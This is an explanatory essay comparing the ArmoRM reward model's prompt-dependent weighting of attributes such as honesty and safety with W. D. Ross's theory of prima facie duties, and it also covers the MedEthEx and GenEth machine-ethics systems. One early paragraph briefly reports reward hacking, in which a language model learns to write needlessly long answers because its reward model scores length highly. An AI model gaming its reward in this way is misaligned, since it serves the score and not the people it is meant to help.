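# Prompt-dependent gating of reward attributes as a model of weighing prima facie duties

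## How a reward model weighs attributes prompt by prompt

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a user's prompt and a candidate answer and outputs a score, which developers use as a stand-in for human preference when they train an AI system. Most reward models output only that score. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model with a visible intermediate step. ArmoRM first scores an answer on 19 named attributes, including honesty, safety, helpfulness and verbosity. A small network, the gate, then takes the prompt and outputs one weight per attribute, and the weighted scores add up to the final score. Because the weights depend on the prompt, safety can count heavily when someone asks about poisons and very little when someone asks for help with an integral.

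Weighing attributes prompt by prompt resembles the account of moral judgment that the British philosopher W. D. Ross gave in 1930. Ross held that several duties usually bear on an act and that people have to judge their relative weight case by case. He called a consideration a *prima facie duty* if it always counts towards an act being one's duty but other considerations can outweigh it, as with having made a promise. One's *duty proper* is what one ought to do in the situation, given all the prima facie duties. *Particularism* is the family of views that deny moral principles a fundamental role in moral truth or moral judgment.

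ArmoRM changes the weights on honesty, safety and other attributes with each prompt. This might be a model of weighing duties, or it might only reproduce the trade-offs that annotators made on average. A particularist will doubt that any fixed list of attributes with adjustable weights could be the right kind of model. The answer depends largely on what the gate takes as input, what form its output has, and what its training rewards.

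### Scores from choices

The usual raw material for a reward model is a set of comparisons. A person, or another AI model, looks at a prompt and two answers and marks one answer as better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard way of turning such choices into scores. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the answers, and r(x, y) for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, says that the probability of preferring y₁ is

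P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

Dividing top and bottom by the first term turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), a logistic function of the difference in scores, d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

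The comparisons record which answer won but not why. A long, honest, slightly rude answer may beat a short, evasive one, and the data do not show which of those features led to the preference. The formula also ranks all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Developers mostly use the finished reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers in a running system. Both uses strongly favour high-scoring answers, so errors in the scoring affect the answers, which engineers call reward hacking. In the standard example, a reward model gives long answers higher scores, and the language model learns to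 write needlessly long ones.

Wang and colleagues wanted to address this problem with a reward model that people can inspect and steer, and its likeness to Ross's theory is a by-product. They give the hypothetical example of a high score that comes 40% from an answer's helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who could see that split would know what was wrong and could shift all the weight to helpfulness.

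### Nineteen attribute heads

ArmoRM starts from Llama-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Wang and colleagues used a version that had already been trained as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. They removed its output layer and kept the rest, the backbone, to turn text into features. The backbone takes in the prompt x and the answer y together, and its final layer produces a long list of numbers, written f(x, y), at the last word-piece of the answer.

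The model has 19 attribute heads on top of the backbone. Each head is a linear function that multiplies the features by its own coefficients and adds up the results to give a score rᵢ(x, y) for attribute i. Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients by regression, minimising the squared difference between the predicted scores and existing ratings. Their formula would also allow the backbone to change during this step, but in the actual training they froze it, saved the features to disk and ran an ordinary linear regression on a CPU. This takes little compute, but it limits what the heads can detect. A head for honesty can only use the information about honesty that a linear function can extract from features that an overall-preference model had already shaped.

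The ratings came from eight public datasets, which Wang and colleagues list in the version of the paper for the EMNLP 2024 conference.

| Dataset | Rated examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | is safe (yes or no) |
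| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | for code: complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a judge model's rating |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; adds ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction following |

The datasets use different scales, so Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to a 0–1 scale, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. Helpfulness appears twice, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept these similar attributes separate because the judges, who were people for one dataset and GPT-4 for the other, followed different rubrics. Each example has ratings only from its own dataset, and the regression leaves out the missing ratings.

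Only a few attributes in the table resemble Ross's duties: honesty, truthfulness, safety and perhaps helpfulness. The others concern quality or craft, and five of them concern computer code. No dataset in the table rates answers for both honesty and safety, so any information in ArmoRM about how those two trade off must come from the gate.

### The gate and the correction for length

Wang and colleagues use a gate because they considered the simplest way to combine the 19 scores into one, a fixed set of weights, too rigid. They argue that safety should have a large coefficient for prompts that could easily draw out unsafe answers, so that unsafe answers rank below safe ones. For mathematics problems, safety matters less and the attributes related to helpfulness should come first.

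The gate is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its input is the backbone's list of features at the last word-piece of the *prompt*. Llama-3 processes text from left to right, so these features are the same whatever answer follows, and the backbone has computed them anyway on its way to the answer. The gate's output is 19 raw numbers zᵢ, which a softmax function turns into weights:

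gᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The softmax makes all 19 weights positive and makes them sum to one, so giving more weight to safety means giving less to something else. An attribute's weight can be negligibly small, but it can't be zero or negative. The gate also takes only the prompt as input, so it sets the same honesty weight for a flagrant lie and a slight exaggeration in reply to the same prompt, and the difference in honesty can affect the reward only through the attribute scores.

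The positive weights caused a practical difficulty. Most of the attribute scores correlate strongly with verbosity, and if every weight is positive the total inherits the bias towards long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected each score before weighting it:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbose.

Here r_verbose is the score from HelpSteer's verbosity head. Each attribute has its own constant λᵢ, chosen so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback dataset. If λ for helpfulness were 0.5, an answer with a raw helpfulness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.6 would have a corrected score of 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Because λᵢ is the same for every prompt, some correlation, positive or negative, may well remain for a particular kind of prompt, even though the correction removes it over the dataset as a whole.

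The final score is the weighted sum

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) r′ᵢ(x, y).

Substituting the correction into the sum gives the net coefficient that multiplies each raw score. This coefficient equals the gate weight for every attribute except verbosity, whose coefficient is g_verbose − Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ. That value can be negative, as it is for the sample prompt that Wang, Xiong and colleagues run on ArmoRM's model card, the public page that documents the model.

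### Training the gate

The gate has to learn its weights from comparisons, because nobody has written down that honesty should get 0.3 for one question and 0.1 for another. Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and the attribute heads, then trained the gate and β with the Bradley-Terry loss, using βR as the score. The scalar β, which they started at 100, controls how confident a prediction a given difference in R produces. The scores range from roughly 0 to 1, so without β even a full point's difference would give a probability of only 0.73.

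The comparisons came from ten datasets totaling about a million pairs. UltraFeedback supplied the most, with 340,000. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K added comparisons involving harmful content, and PRM-Phase-2 added 80,000 pairs on mathematical reasoning. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs, roughly ten passes through the data, and took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

A short calculation shows what each pair does to the weights. Let Δᵢ be the lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one on attribute i (after the correction), let ΔR = Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ be its lead overall, and let p be the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. A step of gradient descent then pushes zᵢ by an amount proportional to

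β (1 − p) gᵢ (Δᵢ − ΔR).

The weight on an attribute tends to rise when the chosen answer's lead on that attribute exceeds its overall lead, and to fall when it does not. If the model had already predicted the choice with confidence, p is close to 1 and the weights change little. The gate has one set of parameters for all prompts, so an update from one prompt also changes the weights for prompts with similar features. Training adjusts the weights only to better predict people's choices, so honesty gains weight on a class of prompts if the honesty score helps predict which answers people picked there, whatever the reason.

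### One pair of answers under two prompts

An example with invented scores on three attributes illustrates the effect of changing the weights. Answer A scores 0.9 on helpfulness, 0.7 on honesty and 0.5 on safety. Answer B, which is more guarded, scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 on the same attributes. The example leaves out the correction for length.

One prompt is harmless, and the gate outputs weights of 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.35 for honesty and 0.05 for safety. Then

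R(A) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.81,

R(B) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.565.

The other prompt is risky, and the weights become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Now

R(A) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62,

R(B) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78.

The risky prompt reverses the order of the two answers. With β = 10, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a probability of about 0.92 of being preferred under the harmless prompt and about 0.17 under the risky one. A different β would move these probabilities closer to or further from 0.5 without changing which answer is favored. If the weight on honesty stays at 0.2, the favored answer switches from A to B when the weight on safety passes about 0.42.

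The same numbers illustrate the training rule. Under the harmless prompt, A leads by 0.5 on helpfulness and trails by 0.1 on honesty and 0.4 on safety, for an overall lead of 0.245. If annotators pick A, helpfulness is the only attribute whose lead exceeds 0.245, so training raises its weight slightly and lowers the other two. If annotators keep picking B on prompts like this one, training shifts weight from helpfulness to honesty and safety until the model predicts B.

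The example simplifies by keeping each answer's scores the same under both prompts. In ArmoRM they would change, because the attribute heads take the prompt and the answer together. The same paragraph about household chemicals may get a high safety score as a reply to a question about cleaning and a low one as a reply to a question about poisoning. Fixed weights could then put A first under one prompt and B first under the other, which would be impossible if the scores stayed the same. So when ArmoRM ranks two answers differently under different prompts, this does not by itself show that the gate changed the weights. To tell, one has to look at the weights and the scores separately, which ArmoRM's design makes possible.

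### What the gate adds on benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) was the usual test for reward models that year. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected answer, and a model gets the pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. The overall result averages four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), together with some older test sets at half weight.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 at the time, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that had supplied its backbone. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.2 when judging the answers directly, and a reward model more than forty times ArmoRM's size scored 89.3. Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison that is more useful for the question about weighing. They kept the attribute heads and the length correction but replaced the gate with learned weights that stay the same for every prompt.

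| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model (the backbone) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Attribute heads, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| Attribute heads, gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

Splitting the score into attributes added 1.3 points, and letting the weights vary with the prompt added another 4.1, which is decent evidence that prompt-dependent weights predict preferences better than fixed ones. The stated reason for the gate was that safety should dominate on risky prompts, so it is a little surprising that the Safety category gained only two points, while Chat Hard gained 14.5 and Reasoning 4.8. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that the gate helps most in complex and nuanced cases, since the makers of RewardBench regard Chat Hard and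 Reasoning as the hardest categories. They may be right, but a case can be hard for a reward model simply because the worse answer looks good, and that has little to do with conflicting duties.

Chat Hard scores also call for caution because, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out, GPT-4 determined the correct answers for some of the prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. UltraFeedback, the largest source of data for both ArmoRM's heads and its gate, contains such judgments. The version with fixed weights learned from the same data, so this bias cannot fully explain why the gated version did better. However, a flexible gate could have exploited the bias more than fixed weights could.

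These results are out of date, and accuracy alone is no longer a reason to choose ArmoRM. By 2025 the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturation. Its successors are harder. In most categories of RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the best result at publication was 84.1. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle content errors and whether style skews its judgments. In a comparison that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, ArmoRM scores 69.2 on RM-Bench overall and 55.8 on its hardest part, while the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 96.0 and 93.5. The two models are the same size, but the Skywork model learned from a set of 40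 million preference pairs.

People still use ArmoRM. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models on social and moral material, and ArmoRM was one of the two most downloaded dedicated reward models in the pool. The paper examined five models closely, and ArmoRM is the only one of them with a gate. On Gretel, a set of paired safe and unsafe answers, it scored the safe answer higher in 84.8% of cases, fourth among the five. Its weakest category on that test was discrimination (76.4%), as it was for three of the other models. On Moral Stories, which contrasts an action that follows an unstated social norm with one that breaks it, ArmoRM was right in 89.8% of cases. On ETHICS, a collection of items based on several moral theories, it scored 73.8%, second among the five.

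The ETHICS figure needs careful reading because Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that results on two of its five parts, commonsense morality and utilitarianism, varied widely with the wording of the task. They advise against treating differences on those parts as differences in ethical judgment. The Gretel result is more informative because the gate is supposed to raise the weight on safety for these prompts. The five models differ in training data and much else, so the result does not isolate the effect of the gate, but it does make it hard to argue that a gate makes a reward model especially reliable where safety is at stake. RewardBench rank did little to predict performance on the three tests, and the model with the highest RewardBench score of the five came first in none of them.

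Another limit is that ArmoRM's gate sets its weights using only the prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation. Two people who type the same words therefore get the same weights, even if they rank honesty and tact differently. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular person would prefer, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scores below 76% in every domain.

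### Later uses of the design

Prompt-dependent weights have remained in use since ArmoRM lost its place on the leaderboards. The most direct descendant is Muhakim, a reward model for Turkish legal texts that Uğur, Göksu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mecellem Models*. It scores an answer on five attributes: accuracy of references to statutes, legal accuracy, references to case law, linguistic coherence and depth of coverage. A gate takes the legal question and outputs five non-negative weights that sum to one. As in ArmoRM, the heads learn from labelled scores and the gate from pairs of answers, and a last stage removes the advantage of long answers.

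Uğur and colleagues justify the gate by arguing that a question about regulations calls above all for the right statute, and a question about precedent for the right cases. They then used Muhakim to compare language models that they had trained further on Turkish legal text with the original versions. The comparison used 116 legal questions, each with between 5 and 100 tokens (word-pieces) of a reference text. With 5 to 20 tokens, the further-trained models scored higher on all five attributes, but with 100 tokens, the larger of the two original models came out slightly ahead. The same company built Muhakim and the models it judged, which is a reason not to rely on the rankings. The justification for the gate is more relevant to the comparison with Ross. On that justification, the weights depend on the *kind* of question, and a lawyer could write down most of the reasoning in advance as a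 short list of rules, whereas case-by-case judgment is supposed to handle what such rules leave unsettled.

ArmoRM's training needs many ratings on separate attributes, which are much scarcer than plain comparisons. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on both kinds of data at once. One head outputs an overall score and other heads score the attributes, all on the same backbone. The loss is the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons and the squared error on ratings. The backbone is trained too, so both kinds of data shape its features. In one test, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a modest amount of data, joint training raised the attribute heads' result on RewardBench from 66.0 to 79.9 and on RM-Bench from 52.0 to 64.4.

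For a comparison with ArmoRM, they added a gate of the same type. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on RewardBench's four main categories with much less data. It used 20,000 rated examples and 80,000 comparisons, while ArmoRM used 585,400 rated examples and about a million comparisons for its gate. ArmoRM scored higher on Reasoning, and the newer model scored higher on Chat Hard.

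Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average of the attribute scores. One condition is that attribute scores and overall preference tend to rise together. This is sensible for ordinary data, where a better answer tends to be better in most respects, but it makes the theorem least reassuring in the cases a moral philosopher cares about, where an answer gains on one attribute by losing on another. An answer can meet the minimum average and still score very low on honesty.

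In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) move the gate from the reward model into the language model that writes the answers. They first train several versions of a language model, called experts, each towards one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A gate then mixes the experts. At every layer, the gate takes the current internal state and outputs mixing coefficients, so the mixture varies within a single answer as well as between prompts. Instead of the softmax, they use a related function that can output exact zeros and ones, so an expert can drop out completely. They train a population of gates with an evolutionary procedure that recombines and randomly alters them, then retains those that together cover the widest range of good trade-offs. After training, one gate is chosen from this population to match a user's priorities.

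Kong and colleagues cite ArmoRM as a forerunner, but they distinguish a user's priorities, such as equal concern for helpfulness and safety, from the mixing coefficients that best serve those priorities. The best coefficients can differ between a safe prompt and a risky one, even when the priorities stay the same, because the available trade-offs differ. In one of their tasks, setting the coefficients equal to the priorities lost as much as 24.7% of the attainable benefit. ArmoRM does not represent priorities separately. If its weight on safety rises from 0.05 to 0.6 between two prompts, that change alone does not show whether safety matters more in the second case or the safety score has become a better predictor of which answer people will pick.

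## The case that gating models Ross's weighing of duties

Treating ArmoRM's weight on safety as a measure of how much safety matters for a given prompt requires a moral theory in which the importance of a consideration changes from case to case. Ross's theory is the obvious candidate. Nobody seems to have defended the full comparison in print, but philosophers, people who build reward models, and a small group who put Ross's duties into software about twenty years ago have each developed parts of it. Together, these parts make a fairly good case.

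### A promise and an accident

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) considers a person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but who could prevent a serious accident or bring help to its victims by breaking the appointment. Ross thinks breaking it is justified, and hardly anyone disagrees, but there is dispute about why it is justified.

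Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, never give way to a duty such as relieving distress, which leads to the wrong answer in the accident case. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, two of Ross's contemporaries, held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross agreed with their answer about the accident but thought they gave the wrong reason for it, and he used another case to show this. In it, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom nobody has promised anything. The two acts have otherwise equal effects. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise for the sake of one unit. Ross thought only a much greater difference could justify doing so.

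A utilitarian can reply that broken promises damage trust, so keeping the promise yields 1,000 + x units and breaking it 1,001 − y. Ross answered that if we raise the benefit to B until breaking the promise again produces slightly more good overall, Moore's theory requires people to break their word for a very small net gain.

On Ross's account, the promise creates one prima facie duty and the victims' distress creates another. Helping is right because it is, in the circumstances, "more of a duty", but the promise keeps its force even when it is outweighed. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that might be false, and he meant an objective fact about the situation. A prima facie duty arises from one element of an act's nature, such as keeping a promise, while duty proper depends on the act's whole nature.

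### Seven duties without a ranking

Ross listed seven kinds of prima facie duty and tied each to a definite circumstance. The last column gives the closest ArmoRM attribute, if there is one.

| Duty | What it rests on | Nearest attribute in ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | a promise, explicit or implied | honesty, truthfulness (in part) |
| Reparation | one's own earlier wrong | none |
| Gratitude | services that others have done one | none |
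| Justice | a distribution of happiness that does not match merit | none |
| Beneficence | beings whose condition one can improve | helpfulness |
| Self-improvement | one's ability to become more virtuous or intelligent | none |
| Non-maleficence | the fact that an act would injure others | safety |

Ross did not claim that his list of duties was complete or final. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he came to treat justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence, which leaves five basic duties. Honesty is not one of them, because Ross derived the duty not to lie from the duties not to injure others and to keep promises. A lie injures the person who hears it, and it breaks the implicit promise to speak sincerely that people make when they enter a conversation.

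The duty of non-maleficence tends to be more stringent than the duty of beneficence, so in general one may not kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one person to give alms to another. Duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude also usually outweigh the general duty to do good. Ross declined to turn these tendencies into a ranking. The University of Colorado's lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* include a passage in which he wrote that he could see no general rules for estimating how stringent one prima facie duty is compared with another. For most cases he fell back on Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. He called this sense of one's particular duty "highly fallible" but said that people have no other guide.

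A single duty also varies in stringency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross held in his later book *Foundations of Ethics* that a promise to visit a sick friend binds more than a promise to go to the theatre, an explicit promise more than a casual one, and a recent promise more than an old one. Ross was replying to the philosopher W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who had argued that utilitarianism best explains the strength of promises. The entry's author thinks the reply seems to help the utilitarian, because on Ross's account a promise binds more when more value is at stake and when the other person's expectations are greater, and a utilitarian counts both. The comparison with a gate requires only that a duty's strength vary with the circumstances, whatever the explanation.

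Ross was much more confident about the list of duties than about how to apply it. He thought a mature person who reflects on promising can see that a promise creates a claim, as certainly as they can see that an axiom of geometry is true. Judgments about duty proper have no such certainty, because they are neither self-evident nor deducible from the principles. He compared them to judgments about a poem. A reader may find some of its qualities beautiful and others not, but can't logically deduce a judgment of the whole poem from these. For duty proper, Ross thought the best we can do is study the situation as fully as possible and form a "considered opinion".

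### Matching the terms

Ross's theory separates which considerations count from how much each counts in a given case, and ArmoRM has a component for each. Each attribute score corresponds to how far an act fulfils or breaches one duty, and the gate weight corresponds to how stringent that duty is in the circumstances. The weighted total corresponds to the balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, and the answer with the highest total corresponds to duty proper.

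Wang and colleagues also trained the two layers separately, fixing the attribute heads before they trained the gate. The model has no parallel to Ross's claim of certainty, however. He compared the prima facie duties to axioms of geometry, and few people would make that comparison for a regression on GPT-4's ratings.

The first step of the analogy, from attributes to duties, already has defenders. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a test of which values language models pick up from examples, treats the common aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as prima facie duties, which models should generally fulfil but which can conflict. It considers them similar in content to beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence.

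In the accident case, to use invented numbers, keeping the appointment might score 1.0 on fidelity and 0.1 on beneficence, while helping the victims and phoning the friend to apologise might score 0.2 and 0.9. If the appointment is trivial and the accident serious, a gate might output weights of 0.2 for fidelity and 0.8 for beneficence. Keeping the appointment then totals 0.28 and helping totals 0.76. If instead the friend needs a lift to an operation and the accident has left only a dented bumper and a shaken driver, the gate might reverse the weights. Keeping the appointment then totals 0.82 and helping totals 0.34.

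The promise still counts in the version where it is outweighed. Someone who helps the victims but forgets to phone the friend might score 0 on fidelity, for a total of 0.72 instead of 0.76. Because ArmoRM's softmax makes every gate weight positive, an outweighed attribute always keeps some influence, and it can decide between two answers that are otherwise equally good. This is perhaps the most attractive feature of the analogy, since many simpler ways of resolving conflicts, such as applying only the most important rule, discard the outweighed consideration.

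The total reward score matches Ross's theory less closely. Ross wrote that right acts have the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness among the acts open to the agent. This criterion is comparative, as reward scores are. But scores come in degrees, whereas an act either is one's duty or is not. *More Right than Wrong* argues that Ross never made sense of the relation between prima facie duty and duty proper, and proposes speaking only of what one has *most* duty to do. Reward scores fit that revision well. *What Are Prima Facie Duties?* defends Ross as coherent and denies that he was, or should have been, a scalar deontologist, someone who treats rightness as a matter of degree. On that view, it is safer to attach moral meaning only to which answer scores highest.

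One can even state a Rossian theory without a total. In *Rossian Minimalism*, Markosian uses the formula that an act is right if and only if it satisfies a prima facie duty and no alternative satisfies a more stringent one. This formula handles the accident case without adding anything up. So the sum in ArmoRM's final step is an optional assumption for a follower of Ross.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) also uses context to set weights, but applies them to whole moral theories. In its worked example, an agent starts with a credence (degree of confidence) of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and the only contextual feature is limited resources. In one room, the agent multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 and leaves deontology alone, so the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to sum to one. In the other room, both multipliers are 1, so the credences stay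 the same. The arithmetic resembles a gate's, but a credence measures how far the agent trusts a theory, whereas Ross was certain that promises and distress both count and doubted only how much each counts in a given case.

### Strict priorities and fixed weights

A strict priority ordering compares two acts on the top duty and considers the next duty only to break a tie. Ross's two cases rule out both ways of ordering fidelity and beneficence. If fidelity came first, we would have to keep a trivial appointment rather than prevent an accident or help its victims, and if beneficence came first, we would have to break a promise worth 1,000 units of good to produce 1,001.

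John Rawls, who put his two principles of justice in strict order of priority, complained that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is only "half a conception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Ross's behalf that strict priority makes a theory systematic but also absolutist. A massive benefit to the worst-off might well justify a trivial violation of someone's rights. Priority rules also would not remove the need for judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) argues that a theory faithful to the complexity of morality will contain conflicts that its priority rules do not cover.

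A weighted sum almost automatically avoids absolutism. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) notes that weights might have to be infinite to enforce a strict priority between principles. ArmoRM's weights are finite, so a large enough lead on a minor attribute can in principle outweigh a small deficit on a major one.

Fixed weights are harder to dismiss, and Ross's two cases do not rule them out. If keeping a promise is always worth, say, 50 units of good, then producing one extra unit for B does not justify breaking it, but saving a life at the roadside does. The University of Colorado slides treat the accident much like this. Keeping the promise gets +5 for fidelity and −100 for beneficence, a balance of −95, while breaking it gets −5 and +100, a balance of +95. The weights do not vary, because the scores already reflect how much is at stake.

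Wang and colleagues called fixed coefficients too rigid, and their gated model predicted preferences better, but that is evidence about annotators' choices, not about duties. The earlier attempt to implement Ross's theory in a machine provides better evidence.

### MedEthEx

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a project by the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen. Their first program, named after Jeremy Bentham, added up pleasure and displeasure. They then turned to Ross because they thought utilitarian arithmetic could permit violations of individual rights. But they thought Ross's theory lacked a decision procedure, and they argued that if intuition settles every conflict, people can rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They proposed to learn this procedure from cases on which ethicists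 agree.

MedEthEx, their prototype, dealt with one dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are non-maleficence, beneficence, and respect for autonomy, the last of which comes from medical ethics and not from Ross. An ethicist rated each option on each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). The scheme allowed 18 cases, and MedEthEx learned from four of them. The numbers below are the score of the right option minus the score of the wrong one.

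| Case | Right option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Refuses a drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would add some months, in denial about having cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

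Anderson and colleagues remark that linear weights are not expressive enough to capture such verdicts, and the table shows why. Let n, b and a be fixed positive weights for the three duties. Case 1 requires 3a > 4(n + b), and case 3 requires n + b > a. Together they give 3a > 4a, which is impossible. Weights that vary with the case can satisfy both requirements. If n, b and a are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in case 1, accepting wins by 1.6. If they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in case 3, trying again wins by 1.2. The shift also makes moral sense, because the religious patient's refusal is fully their own, while the refusal in case 3 rests on denial.

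This is the best argument that a gate fits moral verdicts better than fixed weights do, but it depends on the scoring scale. If a fully autonomous decision scored +10 for acceptance instead of +2, fixed weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 would get all four cases right. As on the Colorado slides, large enough scores can have the same effect as variable weights. A narrow scale, such as ArmoRM's 0 to 1, leaves less room for this. Variable weights are also closer to Ross's statement that a duty is more or less incumbent "according to the circumstances of the case".

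MedEthEx used inductive logic programming instead of either kind of weight. This technique searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, which here were the same four cases with the options swapped. It produced four clauses, each with a minimum difference for every duty, and an option counts as preferable if it meets any one of them. One clause requires only a difference of at least 3 on autonomy. Another requires at least 1 on non-maleficence and no worse than −2 on autonomy. Together, the clauses mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Anderson and colleagues took this as confirming Ross's view that harming weighs more than failing to benefit.

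### GenEth

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, turned the method into a tool for any dilemma with two options. GenEth starts with a rule that counts every option as preferable to every other, and tightens it as an ethicist enters cases. One example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not intervene. GenEth learns from this only that the preferred option must not lose two points on respect for the driver's autonomy. In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should intervene even though this loses two points on autonomy. The existing rule is inconsistent with that verdict, so GenEth adds an alternative clause under which a gain in staying in lane is enough to make an option preferable. Six cases produced five clauses, which among other things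 allow speeding when a life may be in danger.

GenEth treats two cases with identical ratings and opposite verdicts as a contradiction. The ethicist then has to find what distinguishes them, and that difference becomes either a new duty or a wider scale for an existing one. A gate trained on the same conflict has no way to signal that an attribute is missing. Training can only produce weights somewhere between the two choices, unless the prompts differ in a way the gate can use.

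To test the principles, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four domains and agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, about 88%. The project's own ethicist agreed every time, and the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, about 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases that GenEth had learned from, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle new dilemmas.

GenEth and ArmoRM both learn from examples how to trade off duties or attributes. The Andersons' rules in GenEth compare two acts using people's ratings of each act on each duty, and they output a preference but no number. ArmoRM's gate takes a prompt and outputs weights before receiving any information about the acts. The Andersons relied on a few cases with expert consensus, and held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. ArmoRM's gate learned from about a million comparisons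 that were not filtered for expert consensus.

The rules are also easier to inspect than ArmoRM's gating network. Anderson and Anderson could trace each clause to the cases behind it and cite those cases as a justification. A developer can read ArmoRM's weights for a prompt, but would have to look for the reasons behind them in a network with roughly six million parameters.

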